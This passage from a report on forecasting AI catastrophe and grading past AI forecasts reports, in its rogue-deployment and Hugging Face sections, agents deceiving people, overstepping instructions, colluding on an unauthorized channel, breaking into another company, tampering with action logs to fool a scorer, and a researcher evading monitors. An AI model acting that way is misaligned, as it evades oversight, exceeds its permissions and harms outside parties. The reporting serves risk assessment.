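| Safe versions are much harder to build than attractive versions that would seek power | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power and do great damage | 65% | 14% |
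| Their power grows until humanity permanently loses its own | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith thought he might add a percentage point or two for scenarios that didn't quite fit these steps, and called his numbers "subjective, unstable". In May 2022, about a year after publishing the estimate, he raised it to more than 10%.

Expecting powerful AI sooner makes the first event more likely, but even if that event were certain, the total would rise only from 5.1% to 7.9%. For a larger increase, the later steps would also have to become more likely. They might, since an earlier date leaves less time to learn how to build safe systems, but the forecaster has to argue for that separately.

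The next example is invented and has only three steps. The values in the middle column multiply to 7.5% (0.5 × 0.3 × 0.5), and those in the other two columns are also defensible.

| Step | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI beats top experts at almost every mental task by the end of 2030 | 30% | 50% | 65% |
| If so, some AI systems try to take control | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| If they try, they succeed by the end of 2035 | 30% | 50% | 80% |
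| All three | 0.9% | 7.5% | 31% |

The high total is about 35 times the low one, although no single step differs by more than a factor of six. Most of the public argument is about the arrival date, which contributes the least to the gap. Someone who was certain that the AI would arrive by 2030 but kept the other two middle values would get 15%. People who disagree about the total should therefore probably spend more time discussing whether AI systems would try to take control.

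### What goes wrong in a chain

The multiplication is valid, but people often fill in the wrong numbers. Suppose AI companies are equally likely to turn out careless or careful. If they are careless, there is a 50% chance that AI systems try to take control and an 80% chance that an attempt succeeds. If they are careful, the chances are 10% and 20%. The averages are 30% and 50%, as in the middle column. But most attempts happen when companies are careless, so the chance that an attempt succeeds is

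(0.5 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2) / (0.5 + 0.1) = 0.7.

The total is then 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 10.5%, not 7.5%. Dependence between steps can also lower the total. For example, a clumsy early attempt might frighten governments into taking precautions that make later attempts fail.

The number of steps also affects the result. Ten steps at 80% each give only 11%, and people rarely give any step 99%, so a longer list tends to produce a lower probability. There is no single correct list. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) covers much the same argument as Carlsmith but makes an AI's awareness of whether it is in training a separate condition. One check is to estimate the probability of the whole path directly and compare it with the product of the steps. If the two aren't close, at least one of the estimates needs more thought.

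A chain also leaves out every route it doesn't describe. If attackers had a separate 3% chance of causing a comparable disaster by 2035, and a small group seizing power had a 2% chance, the combined probability would be

1 − (0.925 × 0.97 × 0.98) ≈ 12%,

assuming that the routes are independent. Carlsmith's 5% is often quoted as the risk from AI in general, but it covers only AI systems that seek power for themselves.

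### Can the numbers guide policy?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have a more basic objection, which would apply even if the chain contained no mistakes. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that a probability must be based on something, such as past cases or an exact model. Car insurers have records of similar accidents, and poker players know exactly what is in the deck. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have neither kind of evidence, so they rely on personal judgment, and their estimates can differ by orders of magnitude. A government weighing a policy's costs and benefits would also have to guess how much the policy would reduce the risk.

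One reply is that governments can't avoid such judgments. An official who allows a dangerous technology has in effect decided that the risk is low enough, and stating a number lets others challenge that decision. Governments also prepare for wars and new diseases that have no good statistical record.

Some policies need a more precise probability than others. A safety measure that would halve the risk and cost 1% as much as the catastrophe is worth adopting if the probability of catastrophe is above 2%. The three-step example gives anything from 0.9% to 31%, so it can't show whether the measure is worthwhile. If the measure cost a tenth as much, the threshold would be 0.2%, and the measure would be worthwhile across the whole range. Rough probabilities can therefore support cheap precautions while leaving expensive ones, such as a long pause in AI development, open to dispute. But the assumption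 that a measure would halve the risk is itself a guess, and Narayanan and Kapoor's objection applies equally to it. They prefer to make society resilient, with measures that help whichever forecast turns out to be right.

### Would superhuman AI wait for adoption?

Slow adoption is the main reason to expect a long gap between ability and harm. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think the slow pace of human and organizational change will limit how fast it transforms society. For instance, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years. In an earlier essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that adoption can lag decades behind the technology in uses where mistakes endanger people.

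Kapoor and colleagues call the opposing view, that superintelligence would easily overcome such obstacles, "technological determinism". They attribute it to many AI executives and to some of the industry's strongest critics. The case for it is that earlier technologies took time to have an effect because people had to learn how to use them, whereas a superhuman AI could do much of that work itself. It could redesign a company, write the company's applications to regulators and persuade doubters. Countries and companies that held back would also fear losing to rivals that didn't.

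Even *AI 2027* keeps some of the obstacles. In the scenario, new medicines in 2028 still pass through the US drug regulator at an "excruciatingly slow" pace, while the same AI gains influence over the government and the armed forces. A slow institution protects only against harm that has to pass through it, and an attacker doesn't need a regulator's approval.

The argument from slow adoption is therefore strongest for mass unemployment. It also applies somewhat to the concentration of power, because armies and civil services are slow to give up their staff. It is weak for an AI that escapes control inside the company that built it, because AI companies are the fastest adopters of their own systems. Slow adoption can even increase the damage from cyberattacks, if criminals start using a new model within weeks while hospitals take years to replace old software.

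In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) explain why they find it hard to define a middle ground between their position and that of *AI 2027*. They see AI as a tool that people and institutions will keep under control, while *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo and his colleagues, describes AI that eventually acts for itself. Neither side would have reason to believe a forecast made by averaging their dates.

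A forecaster can still give each view a probability. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, sympathizes with the sceptics, but thinks their best arguments concern only the speed and scale of change and that none of them is decisive. Suppose a sceptic gives the slow view a 75% chance of being right and thinks the risk of catastrophe by 2035 is 1% if it is and 20% if it isn't. The overall risk is

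0.75 × 1% + 0.25 × 20% = 5.75%.

Almost nine-tenths of that comes from the view the sceptic considers less likely.

### Small rogue deployments

METR's first *Frontier Risk Report* (2026) assessed whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between mid-February and mid-March could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs on its own without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but couldn't have made it very hard to shut down. METR expected this to change substantially within months.

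METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes agents that finished software projects that would take an expert days or weeks, but were much weaker at strategy and stealth. Agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their instructions to finish the task or appear to have finished it. METR knew of no case outside artificial tests in which an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power. This difference in motive matters a great deal for a takeover forecast, because an agent that cheats to finish a task has no obvious reason to seize power.

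METR also tested the safeguards by having one of its researchers spend weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving AI. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitoring software with modest effort, but monitors that could read the researcher's notes, as they can read much of an AI's reasoning, would have caught this almost immediately. METR was assessing risk, and its report recorded no large-scale damage. The companies could withdraw without explanation and remove confidential details, and METR admits that it left out some unflattering claims that it couldn't firmly support and that weren't central to its findings.

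### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI's agents escaped an internal cybersecurity evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another were communicating on an unauthorized message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

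The break-in is the strongest evidence so far that AI agents can carry out a large, coordinated attack that nobody ordered. The agents divided up the work, and some risked failing their own tasks to help the others. They were also hard to notice. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one of its teams had seen signs of unauthorized messages in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July didn't understand what those signs meant. OpenAI connected its own agents to the attack only on July 20, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

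Many of the agents had impossible tasks, and they wanted to learn how an automated scorer worked so that they could fool it, which is a much narrower motive than a takeover. Wijk and colleagues report that agents recognized the attack as unethical and outside their task but joined anyway. Some also tampered with records of their own actions, but in the cases the investigators saw, they were trying to deceive the scorer, not people. The investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and didn't cover events after July 13, so they can't rule out other motives elsewhere.

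The incident did little damage. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no sign of tampering with public models. Agents also gained permission to change some of the company's code, according to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, but Hugging Face found no unauthorized change in the software it released. The agents didn't improve their scores, because OpenAI's version of the scorer never made the check they were trying to defeat.

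OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". A forecaster using the three-step example might think such behavior is twice as likely in a world where AI systems will one day try to take control as in a world where they won't. That would raise the second step from 30% to 46%, and the total from 7.5% to about 11.5%. A forecaster who sees the incident as ordinary cheating by more capable agents would change the estimate less. Neither forecaster would learn much about the third step, because OpenAI could still stop the agents once it understood what they were doing.

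### Hacking a simulated company

The AI Security Institute's tests measure ability more cleanly. In April Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that by December two OpenAI models had beaten a much harder network, one in which the institute hadn't deliberately left a way in. They succeeded in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time.

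GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The institute had switched off the model's safeguards, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the model a head start. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, which used real software and hardware, found a smaller advance. GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the "hard" challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and neither model solved any in the top category.

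The testers told the models to attack, so these results don't show whether the models would do so without being told. No real company suffered any damage. The results matter most for harm caused by people using AI to attack, because those people would have their own motives. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded by telling organizations to reassess their resilience now.

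Defenders can use AI too. Hugging Face used it to detect the July break-in, then to analyze more than 17,000 recorded actions in hours instead of days. Safeguards on commercial models blocked the analysis because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so the company used GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model. Attackers can also use open-weight models, and nobody can withdraw a model once its weights are published.

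## How forecasts of AI progress since 2021 have fared

Forecasts of harm start from forecasts of what AI will be able to do, and many of those made since 2021 can now be checked. Most forecasters underestimated how fast AI would progress, but a few forecasts, including *AI 2027* and those of several chief executives, overestimated it.

### Fifty percent on MATH, three years early

In August 2021 the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt published forecasts he had commissioned for several AI benchmarks. One was MATH, a collection of problems from school mathematics competitions. The best model then scored about 7% on it, and the forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022 and 52% by 2025. Steinhardt found the 2025 figure surprisingly high and wasn't sure his own range would have included 50%. In June 2022 a Google model scored 50.3%. Steinhardt (2022) called this "much faster than predicted"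 in *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?* The first year's gain was more than seven times what the forecasters had expected.

The MATH result fell in the far tail of the forecasters' distribution, so they had given it very little probability. The same was true of MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, on which they had expected a score of 57% and a model reached 68%. They did better on two tests of image and video recognition, where the results were unlikely under their forecasts but not extremely so.

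One suggestion for avoiding this error, made in the discussion of *AI forecasting one year in*, is to look at how scores on older benchmarks changed after their release. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year. Someone who knew that would have given a similar jump on MATH a real chance. But this is only one example, and the person who offered it already knew the MATH result.

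Steinhardt then made his own forecasts for June 2023. According to *AI forecasting two years in*, the MATH result was at the 41st percentile of his distribution, meaning he had given a 41% chance to a lower score, and the MMLU result was at the 66th. Both are within the range where a well-calibrated forecaster's results would usually fall. Two results can't establish calibration, but they suggest that a forecaster can learn from a bad miss within a year.

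### Experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament on threats to humanity also included short-term questions, and 38 of its 172 questions had resolved by mid-2025. The table shows how likely participants had thought the actual AI results were, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

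| What happened | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test with long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better than the superforecasters on every row, though neither group did well. On the Olympiad question, the experts' Brier score was 0.84 and the superforecasters' was 0.95, where 1 is the worst possible score.

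Across all resolved questions, the experts lost this advantage, partly because they also expected more from climate technology, where progress was slow. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Experts may be enthusiastic about their own field, which would make their forecasts more accurate only where progress is fast, as in AI. Their better AI forecasts are therefore weaker evidence of superior knowledge than the table suggests.

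Individual participants in both groups failed to beat two mechanical rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The no-change rule did well partly because many questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities, and it would have failed badly on MATH. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still didn't clearly beat the trend rule.

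The institute found no measurable relationship between forecasters' short-term accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk, though it had hoped that accuracy would show whose estimates to trust. The next large batch of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and experts 9%.

### What 421 people expected of 2025

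Enthusiasts forecasting only a year ahead predicted benchmark scores more accurately. The website AI Digest collected forecasts for the end of 2025 from 421 people, mostly followers of its newsletter and social media account. Half of the forecasters expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI, AI Digest and the AI Futures Project analyzed the results together.

| Measure | Value when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
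|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 is a human expert's score) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
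| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

Some of the benchmark forecasts were easier than they look. A few weeks after the survey opened, the organizers updated it to show that OpenAI's o3 model had raised the best scores to 24% on FrontierMath and almost 72% on SWE-bench. Even so, forecasters came very close on two of the five tests. They missed Cybench by 20 points, partly because some assumed companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores for fear of scrutiny.

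Revenue was the largest error. The starting figure of $4.7 billion used an OpenAI number from August 2024, and the true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. If the median forecaster had expected the same growth from the correct starting point, the forecast would have been

16 / 4.7 × 6.4 ≈ $21.8 billion.

About 40% of the error came from the old starting figure, and the rest from underestimating growth. Revenue rose about 4.8-fold in a year, while many respondents had extrapolated two- to threefold growth.

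Respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecasts of a higher rating were 60% for hacking, 65% for acting autonomously, and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. The average Brier score for these median forecasts is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% to each question. A fourth question, about persuasion, could not be scored because OpenAI stopped rating that risk.

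People who expected human-level machines by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than people who expected them later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. This does little to settle the dispute over dates because, as Epoch points out, some people with long timelines also expect benchmark scores to rise quickly but doubt that the scores mean much. Ege Erdil, for example, expects AGI to take decades, and he disagrees with Eli Lifland mainly about how much the scores mean.

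### Ten predictions a year

Nathan Benaich's annual review of AI provides a longer record. Each edition ends with about ten predictions for the following twelve months, and the next edition grades them. According to the State of AI Report (2026), 33 of the 69 predictions graded so far (48%) were hits, 13 were partly right and 23 were misses. Counting each partly right prediction as half a hit raises the rate to 57%. The editions from 2021 onward had 21 hits, 10 predictions that were partly right and 16 misses, or 55% by the same method.

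None of the predictions came with a probability, so nobody can calculate a Brier score or measure calibration. Whether a 57% hit rate is excellent or poor depends on how likely informed people had thought the events were. Benaich and his colleagues say that most of the events they predicted had seemed unlikely, but they chose and graded the predictions themselves. Five of the ten predictions in the latest batch were graded partly correct, so the batch's score depends heavily on how much credit those five deserve.

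With half credit counted, the predictions about companies' products and behavior did best, at 75%, followed by policy, biology, safety and media at 67% each, and research at 63%. Investment and geopolitics did worst, at 38% each, but each had only four predictions, so turning one miss into a hit would raise the score to 63%.

Many of the missed predictions were right about the direction but too early. In 2023 the report predicted that someone would spend more than $1 billion training a single model. It marked this prediction wrong a year later, but the prediction has since come true. A prediction that comes true two years late fails as a dated forecast, though it may still have been useful to a reader who had to prepare.

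### Forecasts that events overtook in 2026

Some forecasts made in 2026 looked too low within weeks. In April, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters how long the longest software tasks that a model could complete 80% of the time would be by the end of the year. The experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours and the superforecasters' was 3.5, compared with a measured 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On May 8, while the survey was still running, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, more than four-fifths of the way from 1.5 hours to the experts' year-end median.

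Specialists who follow AI closely made the same kind of error. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra forecast the year's progress in software time horizons, and by early March the forecast already seemed clearly too low. In *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), Cotra reviewed ten other predictions five months early. The first was that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. Cotra initially thought this prediction had plainly failed, but then found the case more ambiguous.

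Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* quantifies one of its author's forecasting errors. The author had expected AI's time horizon to be about four times as long on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check as on METR's tasks. It turned out to be about 20 times as long, and possibly over 100. A fivefold error is 2.3 doublings, or more than eight months of progress at METR's latest rate. The error also shows that a forecaster can be roughly right about average progress and still badly misjudge which tasks AI will do well first.

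### Chief executives and the 90% of code

Todd compared several groups' forecasts with actual progress over the 18 months to October 2026. The general public and superforecasters underestimated progress, and so did AI experts, to a lesser extent. Todd's own figures for the end of 2026, published in March 2025 and based on continuing existing trends, were also too low. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic. Todd suggests that when they say something will happen in six months, people should expect it in six to 18 months.

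Dario Amodei's best-known forecast is a good test of that rule. In March 2025 he predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and perhaps nearly all of it within a year. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks the 90% forecast as a miss. Todd's correction moves its latest date from September 2025 to September 2026. By late 2026 AI was writing most of the code at the leading AI companies, though that isn't the same as writing 90% of the world's code.

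The forecast was also hard to grade because Amodei didn't make clear whose code he meant. The share written by AI would be very different at Anthropic, across all software companies and across everyone who writes code. An engineer who designs a program, asks AI to write it and then corrects the result may also still do a large part of the work, even if 90% of the lines come from AI. Someone who took "90% of code" to mean "90% of programmers' jobs" would therefore have been much further from the truth than Amodei was.

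As of September 2026, one of the ledger's five settled forecasts had come true, the one about a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad. The misses included Amodei's forecast, Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year. The site chooses the "loudest" predictions, which are probably bolder than most, so its 20% hit rate isn't a fair estimate of how often executives are right.

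### Two scenarios before *AI 2027*

In August 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo published "What 2026 Looks Like", a scenario that made many linked claims about AI, year by year up to 2026. It anticipated $100 million training runs and restrictions on chip exports, more than a year before ChatGPT came out. Scott Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten in 2025 that a reader who didn't check the date could take it for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable" history of the previous four years. OpenAI hired Kokotajlo a year after the scenario appeared.

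Alexander co-wrote *AI 2027*, which gave him a reason to praise Kokotajlo's earlier work. The essay was also clearly wrong to give AI propaganda a large role. An excerpt on the blog Second Thoughts quotes an acknowledgment that such propaganda "hasn't been as effective as feared". This error is relevant to forecasts of harm because the technology improved about as quickly as Kokotajlo expected, but its effect on society was smaller than he expected. The essay is also famous partly because it succeeded, so judging how impressive it was would require grading the other scenarios people wrote in 2021, including the forgotten ones.

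In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published "Situational Awareness", a 165-page essay that called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". Its central trend was that effective compute grows tenfold, or one order of magnitude, a year, with half an order of magnitude coming from more computing power and half from better algorithms. During the first year, models roughly followed this trend, but some were half an order of magnitude above or below it, which equals six months of progress at the predicted rate. Investment in data centers has grown faster than Aschenbrenner expected.

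Revenue looked like a miss. Aschenbrenner sketched $100 billion a year by mid-2026, and in March 2026 the most generous estimate was about $60 billion. But if revenue kept growing at its 2025 rate of 4.8-fold a year, it would get from 60 to 100 in

12 × ln(100/60) / ln(4.8) ≈ 4 months,

which would be July 2026. When a quantity grows this quickly, a forecast can be off by 40% on the amount and by only weeks on the date.

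Aschenbrenner did worse on open models. He expected them to fade as American companies kept their algorithms secret, but in mid-2026 the best Chinese open-weight models were only about three to six months behind the best closed ones. His forecast holds if it meant only that the most capable models would be closed. It is fairer to grade the broader claim that open models would fall far behind, because the essay's case for treating AI secrets as a national-security matter depends on rivals being unable to catch up soon. The forecasts that mattered most to his argument, AGI by 2027 and a US government AI project in 2027 or 2028, are still unresolved.

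### How *AI 2027* came to be "65% on pace"

AI Futures Project has graded its own forecast, *AI 2027*, in more detail than any other forecaster has. In February 2026, its *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* put quantitative progress at about 65% of the predicted pace. This figure describes speed, not the share of predictions that came true. For each measure, the graders compared the actual rate of progress with the rate in the scenario, so 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast.

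In the scenario, the leading company's market value reaches $500 billion in June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI reached that value in October, six months after publication. On a simple calculation, its value was rising at a third of the predicted speed.

On other measures, the speed of progress relative to the forecast was very different. AI 2027 predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached 74.5%. Assuming linear progress, a gain of 2.5 points instead of 13 is 0.19 times the predicted pace. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion by the end of 2025, ahead of the predicted $18 billion.

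To combine these speeds, the authors first averaged within categories such as compute, revenue and benchmarks, then combined the categories. Depending on whether they used means or medians, they got 58% to 66%. Averaging all 15 individual predictions instead gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The difference comes mainly from compute, which accounts for seven of the 15 predictions and was mostly on schedule. Suppose the seven were running at 95%. For the overall mean to be 75%, the other eight would have to average

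(15 × 0.75 − 7 × 0.95) / 8 = 0.575.

The authors preferred to average by category because they care more about what AI can do than about how many chips trained it. That choice is sensible, and it happened to give the lower score. But a reader who cares most about whether companies are building data centers on schedule could defend using the higher one.

The scenario has AI go from automating coding to superintelligence during 2027, 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, this would happen 32 to 51 months after publication, from late 2027 to mid-2029. When the authors allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, they got mid-2028 to mid-2030.

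### A better grade in August

By August 2026 the AI Futures Project estimated the pace at 70% to 90% and used 75% as its central figure. Taken at face value, a rise from 65% after ten months to 75% after 16 would mean that progress in between ran at

(16 × 0.75 − 10 × 0.65) / 6 ≈ 0.92

of the scenario's speed. But the authors had also changed the method. They dropped old predictions, including the one about SWE-bench and those about computing power in late 2025, and began to grade AI's effect on research separately for public models and for models inside companies. So the two percentages aren't a clean before-and-after comparison, and some of the apparent acceleration may come from the change.

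The predictions about society were less accurate than those about technology. In the scenario, the Chinese government brings its AI companies together in mid-2026 and gives them priority for chips, but the authors saw no sign of this. Their largest quantitative error was in predicting how much the public would care about AI, though they suspect they chose a poor survey to measure it. They had also put the leading American company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but in February they estimated the real lead at zero to two months.

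Measuring progress as a speed can mislead when the estimate of the starting point changes. The grade for research uplift was only 17% in February, largely because the authors had decided that AI was less helpful in early 2025 than they first thought. When they published, METR hadn't yet released the trial in which AI slowed programmers down. Suppose they believed uplift was 1.2x and would reach 1.5x, but it actually rose from 1.0x to 1.2x. AI would have made two-thirds of the expected gain, yet the pace would look like zero because the final figure only matched their original starting estimate. The authors said on AI Futures Project's blog that this "arguably" made the grade unfairly harsh. By November, however, METR's estimate of AI's effect on progress at Anthropic put reality ahead of the scenario.

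### What outside graders found

Outsiders have sometimes judged the scenario's accuracy more favorably than its own authors have. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) concluded that everything the scenario had scheduled for August 2025 had essentially happened by the end of September, one month late. Counted from April, that is about 83% of the predicted pace. The check covered mostly descriptions, such as agents that can order food but struggle to attract users, and it acknowledged that these were the easiest predictions to verify. But no model had reached the predicted 85% on SWE-bench by the end of September, or by December, when the best score was 80.9%.

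FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) is more informative because its forecasters had disagreed with the scenario's dates from the start. Their median date for superhuman coders was 2032, because they expected delays from research bottlenecks, commercial distractions and government intervention. A year later, they found the scenario's resemblance to real events unnerving. In the scenario, AI becomes good at hacking as a side effect of learning to program, and its developer then keeps a powerful model from the public. Both happened with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, earlier than with the comparable model in the scenario. FutureSearch still moved its median only one year earlier, to 2031.

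That small change was reasonable, because some of the parallels are loose. In the scenario, the government pushes people sympathetic to AI safety out of the leading company. FutureSearch compared this with the Pentagon's decision to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused some military uses. Safety becomes politically suspect in both cases, but the scenario describes a purge inside a company that works closely with the government, while the Pentagon's decision was a break between the government and a company. A grader determined to find matches could count many events like this. FutureSearch notes that it couldn't measure how many of the scenario's details were right.

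### Where forecasters did well and badly

Benchmarks have been easier to forecast than AI's effects on the world, at least in forecasts made a year ahead. Errors about the effects have gone in both directions, with enthusiasts underestimating revenue and overestimating public concern. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, a superforecaster compares AI to a battery that charges faster than it discharges, because AI gains abilities faster than people put them to use. Self-driving cars, for example, need permission from one city after another. The comparison fits cars and public attention better than revenue, because businesses can buy AI as soon as it is useful to them, whereas laws and opinions change more slowly.

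The record provides much less evidence about how a forecast's time horizon affects its accuracy. Steinhardt's group and Steinhardt himself forecast the same benchmark a year apart, each looking one year ahead, and their forecasts differed greatly in accuracy. Forecasters in the tournament were badly wrong about AI over three years, but that isn't enough to show how errors grow with time. Almost no forecast made since 2021 is more than five years old, so any evidence about the reliability of forecasts for the 2040s has to come from much older predictions.

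Informed enthusiasts did not always forecast better than generalists. AI experts thought fast progress more likely than superforecasters did, and progress was fast. But executives, who are even better informed and more enthusiastic, tended to predict advances too early. *AI 2027* predicted faster progress in 2025 than occurred, while Todd found that nearly everyone else predicted progress that was too slow. A forecaster could have done well by predicting somewhat slower progress than *AI 2027* and much faster progress than the superforecasters, though this is easier to see in hindsight.

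### How much the scores can bear

Several of the most detailed grades come from the people who made the forecasts. They aren't always lenient, as the grading of *AI 2027* on compute shows, but they have many choices about how to grade. The clearest case is *AI 2027*'s forecast of 80% time horizons. The graph published in 2025 contained an error. Progress ran at 0.66 times the predicted speed when measured against that graph, and 1.04 times when measured against a central run of the model behind it. A strict grader would use the graph readers saw, while someone testing the model would use the corrected version.

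Vague predictions are harder to grade. *AI 2027* says that companies "frequently" update their models, and a reader of the authors' grading objected that this could mean anything from every few months to every day. Some of its statements were already true when it was published, including a description of how companies write rules for a model's behavior, which the authors admit was an easy one. Counting such statements raises the score without testing the forecast. Redwood Research complained that Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI by early 2027 came with no intermediate predictions that anyone could check.

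Even precise questions can add less evidence than their number suggests. The five benchmarks in the AI Digest survey tend to rise together, because a more capable model does better on all of them. If the errors on *n* questions have an average correlation of ρ, they tell you about as much about a forecaster's typical error as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent questions. With five questions and a correlation of 0.8, that is 1.2. The same applies to the tournament's four AI results. Superforecasters may have made four separate mistakes, or they may have made one mistake about the speed of AI progress that showed up four times.

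The hardest question is whether success with the early part of a scenario is evidence for the later part. Suppose a reader gives a 20% chance to the main claim of *AI 2027*, that AI will soon speed up its own development enough to reach superintelligence, and an 80% chance to steady progress without such an explosion. Both accounts imply better coding agents and higher revenue in 2025. If the early predictions had an 80% chance of coming roughly true under the first account and 60% under the second, their success should raise the reader's 20% to

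(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 0.25.

A result that is much more likely under one account than the other would be far stronger evidence. If some measured speed-up in research had a 60% chance under the first account and 10% under the second, observing it would raise the first account's probability from the same 20% to 60%. The forecasters seem to have recognized this in February, when they put studies of research uplift first on their list of things to watch in 2026.

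## How predictions of AI harm have fared

Most forecasters have underestimated AI's abilities, but people who predicted harm have more often overestimated it, at least for jobs and elections, where the damage has so far been small or hard to find. Predictions about hacking are a partial exception.

### The 47% of jobs at "high risk"

In 2013 the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne estimated that 47% of US workers were in occupations at high risk of automation over perhaps a decade or two. That period ends between 2023 and 2033, and the later date has not yet passed.

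In *Behind the headline number*, Coelli and Borland (2019) retrace how Frey and Osborne reached the 47% figure. Frey, Osborne and a group of machine-learning experts read descriptions of 70 occupations and labeled 37 of them fully automatable. A statistical model then linked those labels to nine features of each job, such as originality and manual dexterity, and gave all 702 occupations a probability of automation. Every worker in an occupation at 70% or above counted towards the 47%.

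Frey and Osborne wrote that they were not estimating how many jobs machines would actually take, but many readers treated their figure as a forecast of job losses.

Coelli and Borland tested the study more fairly than a count of lost jobs would, by checking whether employment grew more slowly in the riskier occupations between 2013 and 2018. Economists already predicted the effects of technology from how routine an occupation's tasks were. Once Coelli and Borland accounted for that, the 2013 probabilities did not improve predictions of employment growth. They attributed much of this failure to the experts' labels. For instance, the experts had marked accountants and auditors as fully automatable, although that job includes interpreting records and interviewing staff.

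The test covered only five years, all before ChatGPT, but later developments in AI haven't supported the ranking either. Frey and Osborne expected transport, office and factory jobs to be automated first, and creative work much later. AI that writes and draws then became cheap and popular while most trucks still had human drivers.

### Ten years of radiologists

Geoffrey Hinton made a much clearer prediction at a conference in Toronto in 2016, when he said that people should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious" that AI would outperform radiologists within five years. He added that it might take ten, according to The New Republic, so even the longer deadline falls this year.

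The number of active radiologists in the US has instead grown by about 10%, according to *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). In May 2026 there were 7,469 job postings for radiologists, 1,470 of which had been open for more than 60 days. Average pay reached $571,000 in 2025.

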